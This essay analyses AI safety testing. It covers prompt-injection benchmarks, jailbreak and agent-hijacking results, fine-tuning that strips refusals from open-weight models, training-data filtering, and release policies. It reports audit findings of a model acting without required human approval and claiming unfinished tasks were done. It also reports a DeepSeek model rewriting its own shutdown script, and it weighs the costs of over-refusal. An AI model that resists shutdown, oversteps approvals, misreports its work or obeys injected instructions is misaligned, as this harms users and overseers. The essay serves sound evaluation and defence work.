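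A developer could avoid this by ending the task when a classifier triggers. That raises *c*, the harm from each wrongful block, because the user gets nothing. This may be acceptable for an agent with access to private data, whereas in an ordinary chat with no tools or private data there is little for a stranger to steal.

The coding figures come from a harsh test, in which the attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios Anthropic used for the results and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what the victim's agent will be doing, and risks detection with each attempt. Even so, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with probes on. A company that lets a coding agent read outside text should not also give it passwords it doesn't need.

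The 0% result in the browser test does not rule out successful attacks. The test made 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios, using attacks that were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Even if every attempt were independent, zero successes in 1,100 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.27%. At that rate, a page visited by 10,000 agents would compromise about 27 of them. Anthropic says the attacks that succeeded in this test were all in low-severity scenarios, so the harm to each victim might be small.

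On a separate benchmark, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% against Opus 5. The success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the other developers' models. Anthropic's models ran with their usual blocking classifiers and fallback but without probes. The other developers' models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

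On the benchmark's coding tasks, attackers had a success rate of only 0.3% against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded on more than half of its attempts on the same kind of task. The benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote for other models, while the stronger attacker had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. A company choosing an agent could reach opposite conclusions about its safety depending on which number it used.

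Scores also change when testers revise a benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts when the model came out. The later 4.8% comes from a version of the benchmark with new attacks and scenarios, so it does not mean Opus 5 became easier to manipulate.

### Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark, although the benchmark tested Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. But Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit. It also refused fewer malicious computer-use tasks:

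| Measure | Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 85.71% | 93.75% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 90.3% | 83.6% |
| Permitted coding requests completed, including sensitive ones | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Gray Swan attacks that succeed on one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The measures give different results because they involve different attackers. In the refusal tests, the user wants to do harm, for example by collecting data on people without permission. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the user is honest and a third party interferes. A model can be very good at ignoring the third party and still too willing to obey a malicious user. Different models also do best in the first two rows, so even the refusal results depend on the kind of work.

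In the audit, one AI model questioned each tested model in about 4,100 sessions, and another scored the tested model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 cooperated more with misuse than Opus 5 and more readily believed claims of authorisation that it could not check. It was also slightly more willing to act without required human approval, but it was less likely to ignore explicit limits or to say it had finished a task when it had not.

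A browser agent for the public reads pages from strangers all day, and most of its users are honest. An internal tool that reads only a company's own records faces few hidden instructions. Its main risk may be an employee who asks it to do something improper and says that a manager approved it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both agents face these attacks over a year, and that each failure does the same amount of harm:

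| | Browser agent | Internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions encountered | 10,000 | 100 |
| Malicious requests from users | 10 | 100 |
| Expected failures with Mythos 5.1 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Expected failures with Opus 5 | 40.6 | 6.7 |

The calculation uses the single-attempt Gray Swan rates and the refusal rates for malicious computer use. Mythos 5.1 is the better choice for the browser agent, and Opus 5 is the better choice for the internal tool. The two models break even when the agent encounters about 27 hidden instructions for each malicious request. If a malicious request does ten times as much harm as a hidden instruction, the break-even point rises to about 270.

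These numbers make the case for using Mythos 5.1 in a browser look stronger than it is. On Anthropic's own browser test, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 without the added safeguards, and neither model failed with auto mode on. Keeping auto mode on probably matters more than which of the two models is used. The public can also get Mythos 5.1 only as Fable 5.1, whose fallback to Opus 4.8 caused most of its failures in that test.

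For an internal coding tool, the choice depends on which kind of misuse worries the company. Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious coding requests, but in the audit Opus 5 was more sceptical of unverified claims of authority. The company can rely less on either model's judgement by checking an employee's permissions in its own software.

It also has to check whether the tool's inputs are trustworthy. Outsiders write some of a company's records, such as customer complaints, supplier invoices and job applications. An accounting agent that can read invoices and make payments is exposed to prompt injection even if only employees can use it. If strangers write a large share of what the agent reads, the case for Mythos 5.1 becomes stronger again.

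These tests leave large gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents that work together, and that most sessions were in English. An internal tool may run for days and take instructions from other agents, so the audit is least informative about the conditions the tool would work in. The audit also used Mythos 5 as the judge and as one of the investigators. Mythos 5 is closely related to the model under test, Mythos 5.1, and could share some of its blind spots.

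The malicious computer-use test had only 112 tasks, so the gap between the two models is nine tasks. Anthropic ran it without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, while the injection tests included fallback, so the two sets of results describe different systems. A company could get a better comparison by running both models on its own tasks, with the safeguards it plans to use, and hiring testers to attack them both as outsiders and as dishonest employees. Because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack, the company should also record which harmless tasks each system fails.

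## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

A company can test an agent with its safeguards on because the company controls how the agent runs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers have the same control over their own copies. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans protect only the copy that the developer hosts. A hosting company can add its own filters, but an attacker can avoid them by running the model on rented computers.

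Open-weight models come with trained refusals, but further training can remove them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. An attacker may therefore only need to download one.

Over-refusal is harder to justify when users can remove a model's safeguards. In the first break-even example, the safeguards on a hosted model prevented 5 attacks. If extra refusal training prevents another 5 but wrongly refuses another 0.5% of the 100 million conversations, it breaks even if each attack would cause $100,000 of harm. If the weights are public and 90 of the 100 attackers use an uncensored copy, the training prevents only half an attack, and the break-even harm rises to $1 million per attack. Honest users could switch to the uncensored copy too, but a small business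 may not want to trust a model altered by a stranger.

Trained resistance to prompt injection keeps more of its value, because the person running the model is the intended victim and has no reason to remove it. However, the attacker can download the same model and privately test hidden instructions on it as many times as they like.

A developer also can't recall a model's weights once they are public. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone later finds a use for the model that does $1 million of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and needs ten days to fix the problem, the expected harm is $100,000. If the weights are public and the harm continues for 300 days, until defenders have adapted, the expected harm is $3 million.

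### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Since attackers could alter them, testing only the released versions would have shown little about the worst case. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

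Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

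Testing only the released model could have been misleading. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it outscored the experts, who got about 20%.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned models with o3, its own closed model, which it had rated below High. For biology it used a version of o3 that does not refuse, and it also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

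| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
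| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused the puzzles, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

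OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI released the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way. The comparison with the High threshold could understate what gpt-oss can be made to do, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A developer has to decide whether to release a model using the methods available at the time, but attackers can keep improving theirs for years afterward.

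Still, this was a much better test than counting refusals, because it measured what an attacker could do after removing them. A developer with a more capable model could use the same approach and decide not to publish it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If users can remove refusals, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size before training gpt-oss, but this had no visible effect on the model's biology scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more thorough filter on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch.

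Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which was about 8% of all documents. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they applied a safety margin to the training data instead of to users' requests.

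The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, where chance is 25%, so they dropped questions that a model could guess from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

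The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject to see whether they would remain ignorant of it. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. Filtering also survived harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous topics. A hospital could therefore accidentally remove a model's protection by adapting it to the hospital's records, if the model was protected only by circuit breaking.

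But 10,000 steps is a small attack by OpenAI's standards. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's test could spend more than 10,000 times as much. AISI also found later that filtering in protein models might not survive further training, which is another reason not to treat filtering as permanent.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They tested general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of the test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap heavily with the dangerous material. Specialists in those fields are the most likely to notice the missing knowledge, so the test did not measure the main loss.

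Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right passage could simply read it, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could combine dozens of papers and explain why an experiment had failed.

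Teaching the models false information about the subject gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and sometimes it even raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A general assistant can do most of its work without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily, but a model that cannot recognise a security flaw is a worse programmer.

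### CAISI's comparisons with American models

In 2025, CAISI tested three Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek against four US models, including gpt-oss. With publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the DeepSeek models were also "far more susceptible" to agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a malicious task.

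CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. CAISI picked the best of 31 public hijacking attacks for each scenario, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks that adapted to the model for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the closed US models.

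GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. Such jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters the developers use online. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the US models had their usual classifiers on. The comparison therefore shows what a user gets from each product, but not which company trained its model better. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service.

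For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. An attacker who can't get past Opus 4.8's classifiers might still be better off with GLM-5.2.

CAISI also tested the models with their trained refusals in place, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. For a model with public weights, the jailbreak results therefore cover only attackers who do not retrain it or download an altered copy. The hijacking results are more useful to a company choosing a model, because an outsider who sends the company's agent a malicious email cannot change the weights the agent runs on.

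CAISI also has a stake in the results, since NIST describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the comparisons, which they can do for the open models by downloading the same weights.

Britain's AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and contained a planted attack route. Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models, which were tested with their outer safeguards off.

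### Release testing at Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

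The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A user who downloads the weights can run the model without those systems and retrain it to accept malicious tasks. Two weeks may have been enough to find faults in the model, but it gave defenders little time to fix the software that attackers would target with the model.

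OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might exceed the threat. It noted that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

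Later tests of GLM-5.3 weakened that reply, which relied on a different model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. But CAISI's 17 September assessment, the latest model evaluation on NIST's list in early December, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

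Chinese developers still rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading companies had released since 2021 and found results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders can't use those to decide whether a model is safe to build on.

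DeepSeek published a more detailed policy on 3 December 2026. It assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the conditions for publishing weights depend on how the model compares with existing ones:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
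| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analyse the risk against fixed "red lines", reduce it, and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's policy requires separate approval for online use and for open weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will remove its online service's safeguards when testing every candidate for open release. About a week earlier, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

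Switching off those safeguards leaves the model's trained refusals in place. To measure the worst case, DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

DeepSeek's policy leaves the company a lot of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The policy requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who release them. But Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee is made up of staff from the company's teams, including the model and product teams, and brings in outside experts only when necessary.

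### Marginal risk and small steps

OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss and DeepSeek's L1 tier both depend on marginal risk, the harm a release enables beyond what people could already do with other models. In the break-even rule, this means measuring *u* against the best model anyone can download.

The argument for releasing a model's weights is strong when a comparable model is already public. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that by December 2025, Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. Withholding one more model of the same quality would hardly inconvenience an attacker, who could switch to another. But it would deprive researchers of a model they can inspect, and companies of one that can process confidential data on their own computers. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders benefit from open models too.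 A volunteer who can't get through the checks for OpenAI's Daybreak can still use an open model to find flaws.

A developer has to apply the same reasoning to the benefits, though. If existing open models already give attackers almost everything the new one would, they probably give honest users much of its benefit too. Comparing a release's full benefit with only its marginal harm makes almost any release look worthwhile.

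Small steps can also add up to a large change. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro took that position in April 2026, about eight months behind the US frontier according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 followed in June, Kimi K3 outperformed it at hacking in July, and GLM-5.3 arrived in August. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss could not solve even the easy simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack, a clear sign of improvement even though the networks were different.

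Equal steps in a model's ability need not add equal amounts of risk. In the earlier example of a 50-step project, suppose each new model raises the attacker's chance of completing a step by one percentage point:

| Release | Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing the project | Risk added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% → 86% | 0.03% → 0.05% | 0.02 points |
| Tenth | 94% → 95% | 4.5% → 7.7% | 3.2 points |

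The tenth release adds about 130 times as much risk as the first, although each model is only slightly better than the one before. A developer who looks only at the difference in test scores would approve all ten.

Wallace and colleagues saw this problem when they judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. They recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually take open models to the High or Critical level. DeepSeek's red lines could serve that purpose for L2 and L3 models, but what counts as L1 depends on which open models are already public. A model that matched GLM-5.2 at hacking would have been L2 in June but would drop to L1 once a stronger open model such as Kimi K3 was public, even though it could do the same damage.

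The lower tier makes sense if attackers already have the stronger model, since withholding the weaker one would prevent very little. The earlier decision to publish the stronger model is therefore the important one. When making that decision, a developer could compare the candidate both with current open models and with those available on a fixed date, such as the day it adopted its policy. In the example, the fixed-date comparison would show a rise from 0.03% to 7.7% for the tenth model, instead of from 4.5%.
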